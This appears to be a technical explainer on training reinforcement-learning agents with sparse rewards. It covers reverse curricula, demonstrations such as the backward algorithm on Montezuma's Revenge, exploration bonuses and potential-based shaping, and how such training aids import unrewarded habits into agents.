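# Curricula and demonstrations for sparse-reward reinforcement learning, and the behaviour they import

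## Sparse rewards and the help that training needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for some of what happens, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. This works well when rewards are frequent, but many tasks give a reward only at the end, such as when a robot has turned a key in a lock. An agent that begins by acting at random may never reach that end, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore start it close to the goal, give it easier tasks first, or show it how someone else succeeded. This help often works, but it can also leave the agent with habits it was never rewarded for.

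At each moment the environment is in some *state*, such as the positions of a robot's joints and of the key in its gripper. The agent chooses an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Most policies assign probabilities to actions, and training adjusts those probabilities. An *episode* is one run from start to end, and the *start-state distribution* sets how often episodes begin in each state. A *rollout* is one attempt at the task by the current policy. The *return* is the total reward in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return.

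A *sparse reward* is one that the environment gives only at rare events, typically once, when the task is completed. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest case, in which the agent receives nothing until it reaches a goal state, then receives 1 and the episode ends. Without discounting, the expected return from a start state is the probability of reaching the goal from there within the time limit. The *success rate*, the share of rollouts from a given start or task that receive the reward, estimates this probability.

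Rewarding progress too, the obvious fix for sparse rewards, can teach the wrong behaviour. Florensa and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has to slide a ring down over a peg. If the reward depends on the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to set the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top first. The sparse reward avoids this problem but is very hard to find.

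### The blind cliff walk

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, reduced the difficulty to a toy problem. An agent starts at one end of a row of N states and has two actions. In each state, the correct action moves the agent one step along the row and the other ends the episode. A reward of 1 lies at the far end. The agent cannot generalise, so knowing the correct action in the third state does not help it in the fourth.

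An agent that picks actions at random succeeds only if it guesses right N times in a row, which has probability 2^−N. It therefore needs 2^N tries on average to get its first reward, which is 1,024 tries for N = 10 and 1,048,576 for N = 20. Each extra step doubles this number. Most tries are short, since half of them end at the first action, so the million tries take about 2.1 million actions in total. The agent may also learn little from a success, because the few useful experiences are mixed in with many near-identical failures. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent replaying its memory in random order needed exponentially more updates than one replaying it in a good order.

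*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) analysed the same walk for an agent that begins one step from the reward. One guess in two succeeds, so the agent learns that step almost at once. The start then moves back one state, and the agent has only one new action to guess because it already knows the rest. Each stage takes roughly as many actions as there are steps from the new start to the end, so the total is roughly 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2, which is of the order of N². An idealised agent that remembers an action after one success needs about 230 actions in all for the 20-step walk, compared with 2.1 million without the moving start. Real learners shift their probabilities gradually and need more successes at every stage, but there is still a large difference. When Salimans and Chen ran a standard learning algorithm on the walk, the training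 it needed grew quadratically with N when the start moved back in stages and exponentially when it did not.

This saving depends on somebody knowing what the state one step from the end looks like and being able to put the agent there. In Salimans and Chen's method, both the knowledge and the states come from a recording of a successful attempt, so a person has already done the search that the agent skips.

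Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious among researchers for its rare rewards, has a similar structure. To reach the first key, the character must get down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of completing each part. Salimans and Chen estimate that random play earns about one reward per half million steps. By the arithmetic above, that is about as hard as a blind cliff walk of 18 steps.

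Still, the cliff walk is close to a worst case. In most real tasks, an agent can make some mistakes and still succeed, and there is more than one way to do so. A neural network that has learned to climb one ladder can also learn to climb the next one faster. The severity of the problem therefore needs to be measured for each task.

### Measuring the success rate

A designer can measure the initial success rate by running the policy many times from the real start, before any training, and counting the successes. Starting closer to the goal will give a higher rate, but that rate doesn't show how often the policy would succeed at the actual task.

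The usual result is zero successes, which gives only an upper bound on the success rate. A policy with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So after n straight failures, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound is 1% after 300 failures and one in ten thousand after 30,000.

Whether that is low enough to worry about depends on how many rollouts go into each policy update. Suppose the number is 500. After 300 failures, the average update could still include as many as five successes, and ordinary training may well get going. After 30,000 failures, there would be at most one success in every twenty updates on average, and help is worth considering. A run of failures only puts an upper limit on the success rate and never shows that the reward is out of reach, though a handful of successes is enough to show that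 it is within reach.

Reviewers of drug trials apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds two questions about how thoroughly the trial looked for them and how many patients it followed for how long. Both questions also apply to training runs that never earn a reward. The reward will stay at zero if a bug stops the success check from recognising a solution, or if the time limit is shorter than the shortest solution. Running a known solution through the environment, if one exists, catches either fault.

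A success rate well above zero can also mislead if agents can succeed by guessing. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents on a task in which an object near the start determines which way to turn at a distant junction. For three of the memory networks tested, agents without further help succeeded 49% to 50% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing between the two turns at random.

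### When relabelling or a bonus is enough

Two remedies leave the start states, tasks and environments alone, and they are worth trying early because they need little from the designer.

Hindsight relabelling suits tasks with many possible goals. When the agent misses its goal, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time as though the state it reached had been the goal, which turns a failure at one task into a success at another. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, tested this on a task in which the agent flips one bit at a time until a string matches a random target. A standard algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. The method requires a policy that takes the goal as an input, a reward that the designer can compute for any goal, and a learning algorithm that can use experience gathered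 while pursuing a different goal. It doesn't require control over where episodes begin.

Relabelling alone failed at first when Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated arm to lift a box to a point in the air, so they started half of the training episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table. Plausibly, an arm that never picks up the box generates no successes worth relabelling until the goals include some easy ones.

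An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, train one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and never change. The agent's bonus is the prediction error, which is high on unfamiliar screens. With this bonus and a more flexible way of combining it with the game's own reward, their agent beat average human play on Montezuma's Revenge, the standard hard case for sparse rewards, without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

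It is less clear how reliably exploration bonuses help. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) held the learning algorithm fixed and varied only the bonus. The newer bonuses brought no significant improvement on the hard games, and on easier games bonuses sometimes did worse than simply taking a random action now and then. Some of the progress credited to bonuses may have come from other parts of the systems.

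Experiments by Malegaonkar and colleagues give a better idea of when a bonus helps. In one, the agent must find an invisible path by probing, and each wrong step sends it back. One bonus raised the success rate from 16% to 56% for one memory network and from 17% to 63% for another, but only from 14% to 18% for an older design. For an agent with no memory, the rate fell from 6% to about zero. A bonus gets the agent to visit places, but the agent still has to remember what it found there. When the task already rewarded each step along the path, the same bonus made four of the five memory networks worse.

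Bonuses can also pull the agent towards the wrong thing. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. At startup the agent can either keep a display of random digits and colours running, or leave it off and inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring. Under a standard bonus for rarely seen observations, every policy that maximises the bonus over 64 steps or more skips the inspection and watches the display. Viteri and colleagues also identify bonuses that avoid this problem, such as one that rewards the total change in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent rules none of them out beforehand. Rewarding novelty also doesn't help when the state space is too big. Andrychowicz and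 colleagues point out that in their bit-string task the agent meets plenty of new states, but there are far too many to visit.

### What each training aid requires

Designers can also use *training aids*, meaning any curriculum or demonstration that makes a sparse reward reachable. A *curriculum* changes the start states, tasks or environments during training. A *demonstration* is a recorded attempt, usually successful, by a person, a program or another model. Which aids a designer can use depends mostly on what the task makes available, above all *reset access*, the ability to place the agent in a chosen state at the start of an episode.

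| Training aid | What the designer does | What it requires | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start states | Begins episodes near success and moves the start back | Reset access, one known goal state, and random actions that can lead away from the goal and back | Steps are irreversible, or resets are impossible |
| Demonstrations | Starts the agent at points along a recording, or trains it to imitate recordings | One good recording with reset access, or typically many good ones without it | Nobody can yet do the task |
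| Task choice | Picks practice tasks that suit the agent's current ability | A pool of tasks from easy to hard, and a success rate for each | The agent fails every task in the pool |
| Generated levels | Has a program produce or select environments (*levels*) | A simulator with adjustable parameters, and an estimate of how far the agent falls short on each level | The simulator cannot vary what will vary in use |
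| Partial solutions | Gives the agent the first part of a worked solution to finish | Solutions that one can cut at any point, and an automatic check of the result | Only final answers exist, with no working |

The requirements for start states are the assumptions that Florensa and colleagues state for their own method. Salimans and Chen describe the trade-off in the row on demonstrations, where imitation needs less control over the environment but generally needs more and better recordings. Reset access is easy to get in a simulator and often unavailable on a physical robot. For a language model, a reset takes almost no effort because the state is just the text so far, and anyone can paste in the first half of a solution.

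### Imported behaviour

All of these aids change which experiences the agent has, so they can change what it learns in ways unrelated to the reward. A very small gridworld can illustrate this. S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall.

```
. . . . .
S # # # G
. . . . .
```

The agent moves one cell at a time and receives a reward of 1 on reaching G. The shortest routes over and under the wall each take six moves, so with γ = 0.99 the return is about 0.95 on either. A policy is optimal if it always takes the upper route, always takes the lower one, or chooses between them at random at S and then follows the chosen route to G.

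If the designer supplies a demonstration in which the demonstrator happened to go over, the trained agent goes over as well. This is *imported behaviour*, which is behaviour that the trained policy gets from the training aid and that the reward does not require. It is harmless in the empty grid. It matters if the upper row runs through somebody's flower bed, which the reward does not account for, or if the agent later works in a building where the upper corridor is closed.

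A single agent going over the wall is poor evidence that it got this behaviour from the demonstration. Agents trained without any aid also tend to settle on one route, because training increasingly favours the more likely of two equally rewarded actions. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* demonstrates this for a simple learner. Better evidence comes from comparing how often agents go over the wall with and without the demonstration. Suppose unaided runs split about evenly between the routes, and all ten runs with the demonstration go over. If the demonstration had no effect, that result would occur about once in a thousand times.

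On this grid, we can easily compare the aided agent with an unaided one, since random play finds G soon enough. On a task with a truly sparse reward, the unaided agent never succeeds, so there is no baseline. The designer then has to vary the aid, for instance by supplying a demonstration that goes under, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Without such a test, the only evidence of import is resemblance. Salimans and Chen observed that much of their agent's game mirrored the demonstration, although they rewarded it only for the score. The agent seems to have imported that behaviour, but some of the resemblance may arise because the game has few other ways through.

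### A benchmark: potential-based shaping

The theory of *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards for progress, provides a standard for how a training aid should behave. Carelessly chosen rewards distort the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it circled near the start.

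Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that such payments must take. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add to the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it climbs in potential and loses it when it descends, so riding in a circle gains nothing. If Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, the added rewards change it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtraction is the same for every action available in s, so the actions keep their ranking and the shaped task has exactly the same optimal policies as the original. Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary, in the sense that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

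Potential-based shaping can change which policy is best in tasks that end, which include nearly all sparse-reward tasks. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0), the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. The agent can't choose its first state, but it can influence this sum through the state it ends in. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, while the other gives no reward and has potential 1,000. For any γ above 10/99, the shaped agent prefers the state with no reward. Setting the potential of the final state to zero fixes the problem.

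When that condition is met, shaping provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but it does not determine which of them the agent will learn. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows why for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. This kind of shaping amounts to choosing where learning starts, because a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates.

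If every cell in the upper row of the gridworld has a potential of 0.5 and every other cell, including G, has a potential of zero, both routes are still optimal, as the theorem guarantees. But once the agent has tried both directions from S, its estimate for going up is higher. The potential still imports a preference for the upper row, because an agent that mostly follows its estimates will explore that row, find the goal there, and perhaps never learn that the lower row is just as good.

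Exploration bonuses don't meet even this standard. Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that neither of the bonuses they tested has the potential-based form, so either may change which policies are optimal. Moving the start states does better, because, as Florensa and colleagues note, a policy that is optimal under one start-state distribution is optimal under any other that covers the same states. But an agent that practises along the upper row of the grid, from the cell above G back to S, will learn a policy that is optimal from S and goes over the wall.

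## Starting near the goal and working backwards

A *reverse curriculum* begins episodes close to success and moves the starting point back towards the task's usual start as the agent improves. The version Florensa and colleagues published in 2017 needs no recorded solution. The designer supplies a single state in which the task is already done, such as a ring at the bottom of its peg, and the program finds the other starting states.

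### The procedure

1. Put the goal state in a list of starts.
2. Reset the agent to a random state from the list, let it take 50 random actions, and add every state it passes through to the list. Repeat until the list holds 10,000 states, then pick 200 of them at random.
3. Add 100 random states from a store of earlier good starts.
4. Train the policy on episodes that begin from these 300 states. Florensa and colleagues made five updates, each on 50,000 time steps, with TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy.
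5. Use the same episodes to estimate the success rate from each start. Keep the starts with a rate between 0.1 and 0.9, copy them into the store, and go back to step 2.

The random actions in step 2 keep the new starts physically possible. Adding noise directly to the joint angles of an arm would often put part of the arm inside another object. The old starts in step 3 keep the agent from forgetting what it has learned. The limits in step 5 remove starts from which the agent nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, because it learns little from either.

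The success rates are rough estimates. Episodes in most of the tasks last up to 500 steps, so if every attempt ran to the limit, five updates would contain only 500 attempts from 300 starts. A start that the agent tries once can only score 0 or 1, and the filter then drops it. Florensa and colleagues accepted this because separate test runs would have required many more attempts, and they found the estimates good enough.

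The method assumes reset access, a known goal state, and random actions that can lead away from the goal and back. Cracking an egg into a bowl violates the last assumption, because an agent that starts with a cracked egg can't make it whole again.

Ivanovic, Harrison and colleagues (2018) point out in *BaRC* that random walks also work badly in systems that are unstable or drift. A few random actions can send a hovering drone so far off that it can't recover, which makes the new state useless as a start. *BaRC* instead uses a rough physical model to work out which states could reach the current starts within a short time, and picks new starts from those. On a simulated car and drone, the agent learned much more efficiently this way than with random walks, but the method requires someone to supply the model.

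### Why practice from other starts can help

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) explains why it can help to train an agent from other starting states, even though it will be judged from its real ones. Ordinary training weights each state according to how often the current policy visits it. If a robot almost never gets its key to the lock, better behaviour at the lock hardly changes its expected return, so training gets almost no signal for improving that behaviour.

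Their remedy is to begin episodes from a *restart distribution* μ (mu) that covers the states more evenly than the real start-state distribution D. They proved that the resulting policy π falls short of an optimal policy π* by a limited amount, even when both begin from D:

η_D(π*) − η_D(π) ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² × max_s [ d*(s) / μ(s) ].

Here η_D is the expected return from D, multiplied by 1 − γ to keep it on the scale of a single reward. ε is an upper limit on how much the agent could still gain by choosing better actions, averaged over the states it visits from μ. The last factor compares d*(s), the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends in state s when it starts from D, with the share of training episodes that start in s. Later theory papers, including *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), call this factor the *distribution mismatch coefficient*.

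Suppose the optimal policy spends 2% of its time in a doorway. If 1% of training episodes begin there, the ratio for the doorway is 2. If one in a million does, the ratio is 20,000, and if none do, it is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² alone is 10,000, so the result is more useful for choosing starts than for predicting performance.

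The guarantee also requires a learner that can find nearly the best available improvement, averaged over the states it visits. Kakade and Langford warn that when the learner can represent only some policies, the one that does best starting from μ may do poorly starting from D. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) proved that good coverage isn't enough on its own. Kakade and Langford's algorithm can fail even when the learner can represent an optimal policy, if it can't also represent the improvements that lead there.

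The theory gives only general advice on choosing the start-state distribution μ, which is to spread it out or to use knowledge of the states an optimal policy visits. It also covers only a fixed μ and one cautious learning algorithm. In a reverse curriculum, μ changes during training, so the theory gives a good reason to try one but doesn't prove that it will work.

### The first experiments

Florensa and colleagues tested their method on two mazes and two tasks for a simulated seven-joint arm. In one arm task, the robot had to bring a ring to within 3 cm of the bottom of a 15 cm peg. In the other, it had to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees clockwise, push it forward and turn it back. They compared the curriculum with uniform starts, which are spread evenly over all the positions from which the agent would eventually have to succeed.

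With uniform starts, the arm succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key. Both tasks included easy starts. The ring was already on the peg in about 14% of the test starts, and the key was somewhere in the keyhole in 22%. The agents learned to succeed from some of these starts but not from harder ones. With the curriculum, agents trained with the same learning algorithm reached the goal from a wide range of distant starts.

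Part of the gain came from filtering out starts that the agent had mastered or always failed from. When Florensa and colleagues expanded from all the previous starts instead, the agent learned more slowly but still did better than with uniform starts. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened performance on the key task.

More recent work casts doubt on whether the starts need to move. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained simulated arms from a fixed mixture of starts. The gripper was far from the object in some starts and touching or holding it in others, and in others the object was almost in place. Without a schedule, the policies learned to succeed from the nearly finished states first and from the distant ones later, and they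 reached success rates of 90% to 95% on three assembly tasks. This took a very large number of parallel simulations. With fewer, the agents made progress near the goal but did not master the whole task, similar to the 2017 result with uniform starts. The comparison is imperfect because Yin and colleagues also rewarded the arm for approaching the object and for moving it towards the goal.

A reverse curriculum may therefore be most useful when computing power is limited, though even then there are alternatives. In *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026), starts produced by interpolation beat a reverse curriculum in both domains where the two were compared. Reverse curricula are still in use, however. *RMTL* (2026) describes a robot whose starts get harder in five levels, with the robot moving up a level once it reliably solves the current one.

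### One pace for each task instance

Many agents have to learn a family of related tasks, such as moving a block to any of a hundred places. A single schedule moves the starting points away from the goal for all the tasks at once, although some tasks may need starts near the goal for much longer. *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) gives each task instance, or *context*, its own schedule.

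Each context has a short ladder of starts, usually five, running from the real start to a state close to success. Training begins at the easiest. After each attempt, the program updates a running success rate for that context and level, in which the latest result counts for 20%. Once it has at least 15 attempts to go on, it applies these rules:

- If the success rate is 0.8 or higher, move one level towards the real start.
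- If it is 0.15 or lower, move one level back towards the goal.
- If it stays between the two for four checks, try one level harder anyway.

A condition must hold for two checks in a row before the start moves, and a waiting period follows every move. Without the third rule, a context with a success rate of 0.5 could stay at the same level forever.

Aphale and Singh use a counting argument to show how a shared schedule can fail. Suppose contexts A and B get five practice episodes each. A needs at least one episode from an easy start and four from the real start, while B needs at least four from an easy start and one from the real start. A shared schedule gives both the same number of easy episodes, so it must fail at least one of them, because A needs exactly one and B exactly four. Separate schedules can satisfy both. Because the needs are stipulated, the example proves that such conflicts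 are possible but doesn't show how common they are. It also doesn't apply to a shared schedule that mixes easy and hard starts at random.

They then trained agents in six settings and tested them from the real start on contexts held back from training. The last three columns of the table give the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the average success rate over training.

| Setting | Final success, no help | Final success, separate schedules | Area, one shared schedule | Area, random levels | Area, separate schedules |
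|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Large maze | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Gridworld with several rooms | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Gridworld with key and door | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Arm lifting a block into the air | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Arm picking and placing an object | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

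Most of the benefit comes simply from having easier starts. Separate schedules were clearly better than a shared one only in the gridworld with a key and door, where picking levels at random did slightly better still.

The conflict was plain when one agent had to learn both to push an object and to place an object on a shelf, two simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection. The agent could learn to push without help, but for the shelf task it needed long practice from states in which it already held the object. Under a shared schedule that steadily removed this help, its final success rate was 0.84 at pushing and 0.00 at the shelf task. With separate schedules, it reached 0.74 at pushing and about 0.61 at the shelf task.

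That result depends on how coarse the ladder was. With nine levels instead of five and 50% more training, the shared schedule reached 0.89 on the shelf task and the separate schedules reached 0.84, though Aphale and Singh ran this version only twice. With five levels and the same extra training, the shared schedule still scored zero. Using one schedule per task, shared by all its contexts, worked better than using one per context, and reached 0.76 on the shelf task. A designer who knows which contexts learn alike can therefore pool them, and should probably try a finer ladder before anything more complicated.

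Pooling the wrong contexts can keep the agent from learning some of them. In another test, Aphale and Singh gave block-lifting tasks with low and high targets the same label. The low targets moved the shared start back too early, and in four of six runs the agent never learned to reach the high ones.

### Signs of failure

**The starts stop moving back.** The agent keeps succeeding from the same region, and few new starts pass the filter. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an arm to grasp a block with Florensa and colleagues' method. Two runs learned to do it from quite different positions. Their system chose starts partly with a *critic*, a second network that predicts the return from each state. A poor critic selects a lopsided set of starts, and practice from those starts does little to improve the critic. Chiu and colleagues trained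 several policies side by side, each with its own critic and starts, and swapped the critics between policies about every 20 rounds. With four policies, this usually improved success from the more distant starts, but with two it often made little difference.

An agent can get worse at reaching the goal from nearby starts while it practises from more distant ones. The success rate on the current starts doesn't measure this loss, so the designer needs to test the agent on a fixed set of starts at several distances from the goal. If success from the nearer starts falls, the usual remedy is to mix more of the old ones back into training.

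**Some starts never produce a success.** The random walks that generated them may have reached states from which the task can't be completed. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that train without regular resets, includes robots stuck in such states, where they collect no reward. Resetting the scene whenever an object fell off the table or left the robot's reach worked better than training the robot to tidy up after itself.

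**Success from practice starts doesn't fully carry over to the real start.** Wong (2026), in *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task*, starts some training episodes from states saved during a robot arm's earlier attempts, choosing the stage of the task the arm currently finds hardest. On a block-lifting task, 14 of 16 runs learned to succeed, compared with 7 of 16 without the curriculum. On a drawer-opening task, average success from the real start was 74%, compared with 70% without the curriculum, but the worst run fell from 55% to 11%. Success from the saved states was 92%. Some gap is expected because those states are easier. More worryingly, good and bad runs did about equally well from the saved states, so practice results could not be used to identify the bad runs. Wong suspects that the bad runs had learned narrow solutions that work only from those states,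 but has not confirmed it. Raising the share of episodes with saved starts from 30% to 50% cut average success on the drawer task to 55%, well below the average without the curriculum.

An average success rate can hide complete failure on one group of cases. In the Meta-World test, the agent trained on the shared schedule learned one task and made no progress on the other, but its average over the two was 0.42, which could be mistaken for partial progress on both. Success rates need to be broken down by task, and by features such as target height that might separate easy cases from hard ones.

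### What the curriculum brings in

One source of imported behaviour is the designer's choice of goal state. Suppose a robot is rewarded for putting a mug anywhere on a shelf, and the saved goal state has the handle pointing left. The earliest practice then starts with the handle roughly to the left, and the robot may keep placing mugs that way. A different saved state could have produced a different habit with the same return.

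The agent's habits also depend on which states random actions can reach from the goal. In the small gridworld described earlier, the routes over and under the wall are equally short. If a turnstile in the lower row lets the agent through only towards the goal, both routes still take six moves, but a random walk from the goal can't pass the turnstile backwards. The starts therefore spread along the upper row until they reach S, and by then the agent has learned the route over the wall. The curriculum favours the upper route even though the method's third assumption holds, since random actions can still reach every cell by going round.

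It is harder to say where the arm's use of contact came from. Florensa and colleagues noticed that their trained arms exploited contact with the peg and the lock, which a conventional motion planner would avoid. The curriculum may have encouraged this, since practice began with the ring on the peg and the key in the lock. But the reward also did not penalize contact, and may even have favoured it. With their discount factor of 0.998, a success after 500 steps is worth about 37% of an immediate one, so if the arm finds the hole sooner by sliding the key along the surface than by aiming carefully, sliding earns a higher return.

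Yin and colleagues' robots offer some evidence that this kind of behaviour doesn't require a moving start. One put a drawer into a cabinet by flipping it repeatedly and then pushing it in, although many of its practice episodes began with a firm grip on the drawer. Another pressed a table leg against the table to grip the leg better. Neither was trained with a reverse curriculum or a demonstration. But many of their episodes also began with the gripper touching the object, so the choice of starts may still have played a part.

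Chance can also produce one-sided behaviour. In the maze, some of Florensa and colleagues' agents with uniform starts learned to reach the goal from one side only, because their first few successes had all come from that side and the update then trained them to move in the same direction everywhere. To separate chance from the effect of the curriculum, the designer can vary the goal state and train several agents from each one. A preference that consistently changes with the goal state came from the curriculum. A preference shared by every run, whatever the goal state, could come from the reward, the environment or the learning algorithm.

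## Starting from points along a demonstration

The reverse curriculum described so far finds starting states by taking random actions away from the goal, which fails when steps can't be undone. A demonstration avoids this problem because it contains a chain of states from the real start to the goal, and a simulator can place the agent at any of them. If the task involves cracking an egg, for example, the agent can start from a recorded state in which the egg is still whole.

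### The backward algorithm

Salimans and Chen need one demonstration and a simulator that can restore any state in it. Their method, which later researchers call the backward algorithm, works as follows:

1. Set the reset point to the end of the demonstration.
2. Start many rollouts in parallel, each from a state at or shortly before the reset point.
3. Replay the few recorded actions that lead up to that state, so that the policy's memory holds some recent history. Then let the agent play on alone.
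4. Count the rollout as a success if the agent scores at least as many points from there on as the demonstrator did.
5. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the points the agent scored.
6. If at least 20% of the rollouts succeeded, move the reset point back a little. Return to step 2, and stop when the agent succeeds from the beginning.

The 20% threshold allows the start to move back while the agent still fails four times out of five. Rollouts from an earlier start still pass through the later part of the game, so the agent gets more practice there. This reduces the risk of moving the start back too early.

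This procedure doesn't reward the agent for copying the demonstrator. The algorithm uses the recorded actions only to fill the policy's memory in step 3. It doesn't train on them, whereas imitation learning does. It uses the demonstrator's score only to decide when to move the starting point. If the agent finds a better way to earn points from some state, it can use that instead.

### The Montezuma's Revenge run

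Salimans and Chen were novices at Montezuma's Revenge, so they recorded their demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The demonstration scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes, less than a tenth of what expert players report. They then trained an agent on 1,024 parallel copies of the game for two weeks, using 128 GPUs and about 50 billion frames. The agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes, more than any previously published result. They had the resources for only one such run, so they could not measure how reliably the method works.

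The result depended on the game running almost undisturbed. The average score fell to 8,400 when 1% of the agent's choices were random, and to about 10,000 under *sticky actions*, a standard test in which the game repeats the agent's previous action with 25% probability at every frame.

On two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, Salimans and Chen found no settings that let them move the agent's starting point all the way back to the beginning of the game. Part of the difficulty was choosing how random to keep the policy, because an agent that is too random makes too many mistakes to finish a long game, while one that is too predictable stops discovering better actions. The agent also saw a shrunken picture of the screen, and Salimans and Chen themselves found these two games hard to play from it.

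### Replacing the demonstrator with a search

A program can also produce the demonstration. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, built an archive of places reached in the game. Two screens count as the same place if they look identical after the program shrinks them to a grid of 11 by 8 grey blocks. The search repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick a place from the archive, favouring promising ones such as those it has rarely visited.
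2. Restore the saved game at that place.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
4. Save every new place, along with the actions that led to it. If the search reached a known place with more points, or with the same points in fewer steps, keep the better route.

The search, which uses no neural network, completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 1.2 billion frames in 57 of 100 runs. Its output is a fixed list of button presses, which works only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way each time.

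The backward algorithm then turns this list into a policy that can cope with disturbances. Ecoffet and colleagues added sticky actions and random delays at the start of the game, and used the routes from the search as demonstrations. Only 40% of training attempts succeeded with a single demonstration, but all five succeeded with ten at once. An attempt counted as a success once the agent could match any one of the ten from the beginning, so a route that was too hard to reproduce didn't prevent success. The five agents averaged 43,763 points with the disturbances.

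*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) improved both stages. The table gives its agents' average scores under sticky actions. In the last column, the search also used information such as the character's room and position, but the trained agent still played from the screen alone.

| Game | Average human | Search using screen images | Search using game-specific information |
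|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 7,588 | Not tested |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 6,954 | 102,571 |

The highest of these scores beats the human world record of about 1.2 million for Montezuma's Revenge. The 2020 agents also outscored the average human on all eleven Atari games that were still unsolved or that researchers considered especially hard to explore. Salimans and Chen's algorithm was half of the system that surpassed their score.

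### When to move the start

In *Backplay*, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) independently developed almost the same method, but with a fixed timetable. For the first 350 rounds of training in their mazes, the agent began fewer than 4 steps from the end of the demonstration. It then began 4 to 7 steps away, then 8 to 15, and so on until round 1,750, when every episode began at the real start.

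The two teams came to opposite conclusions about whether to move the starting point on a fixed timetable. Salimans and Chen tried a fixed timetable on Montezuma's Revenge and found that adjusting the start to the agent's success was crucial. Resnick and colleagues tried waiting for a set success rate and found that it worked but was too slow. They also found that moving the start too quickly harms learning, while moving it too slowly only wastes time. The length of the task may explain the disagreement. A fixed timetable has to be slow enough for the hardest part of the task, which wastes a lot of time in a 15-minute game where some rooms are much harder than others.

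It is also unclear when the order of the starts matters. In the mazes, agents that started at random points along the demonstration eventually did about as well as those on the timetable, but took longer to get there. Both came within five steps of the shortest path in over 90% of mazes. The order mattered much more in Pommerman, a game in which four players try to blow each other up. With 100 training maps and a reward that depended only on winning, the agent given random starts learned almost nothing, while Backplay's agent soundly beat its opponents.

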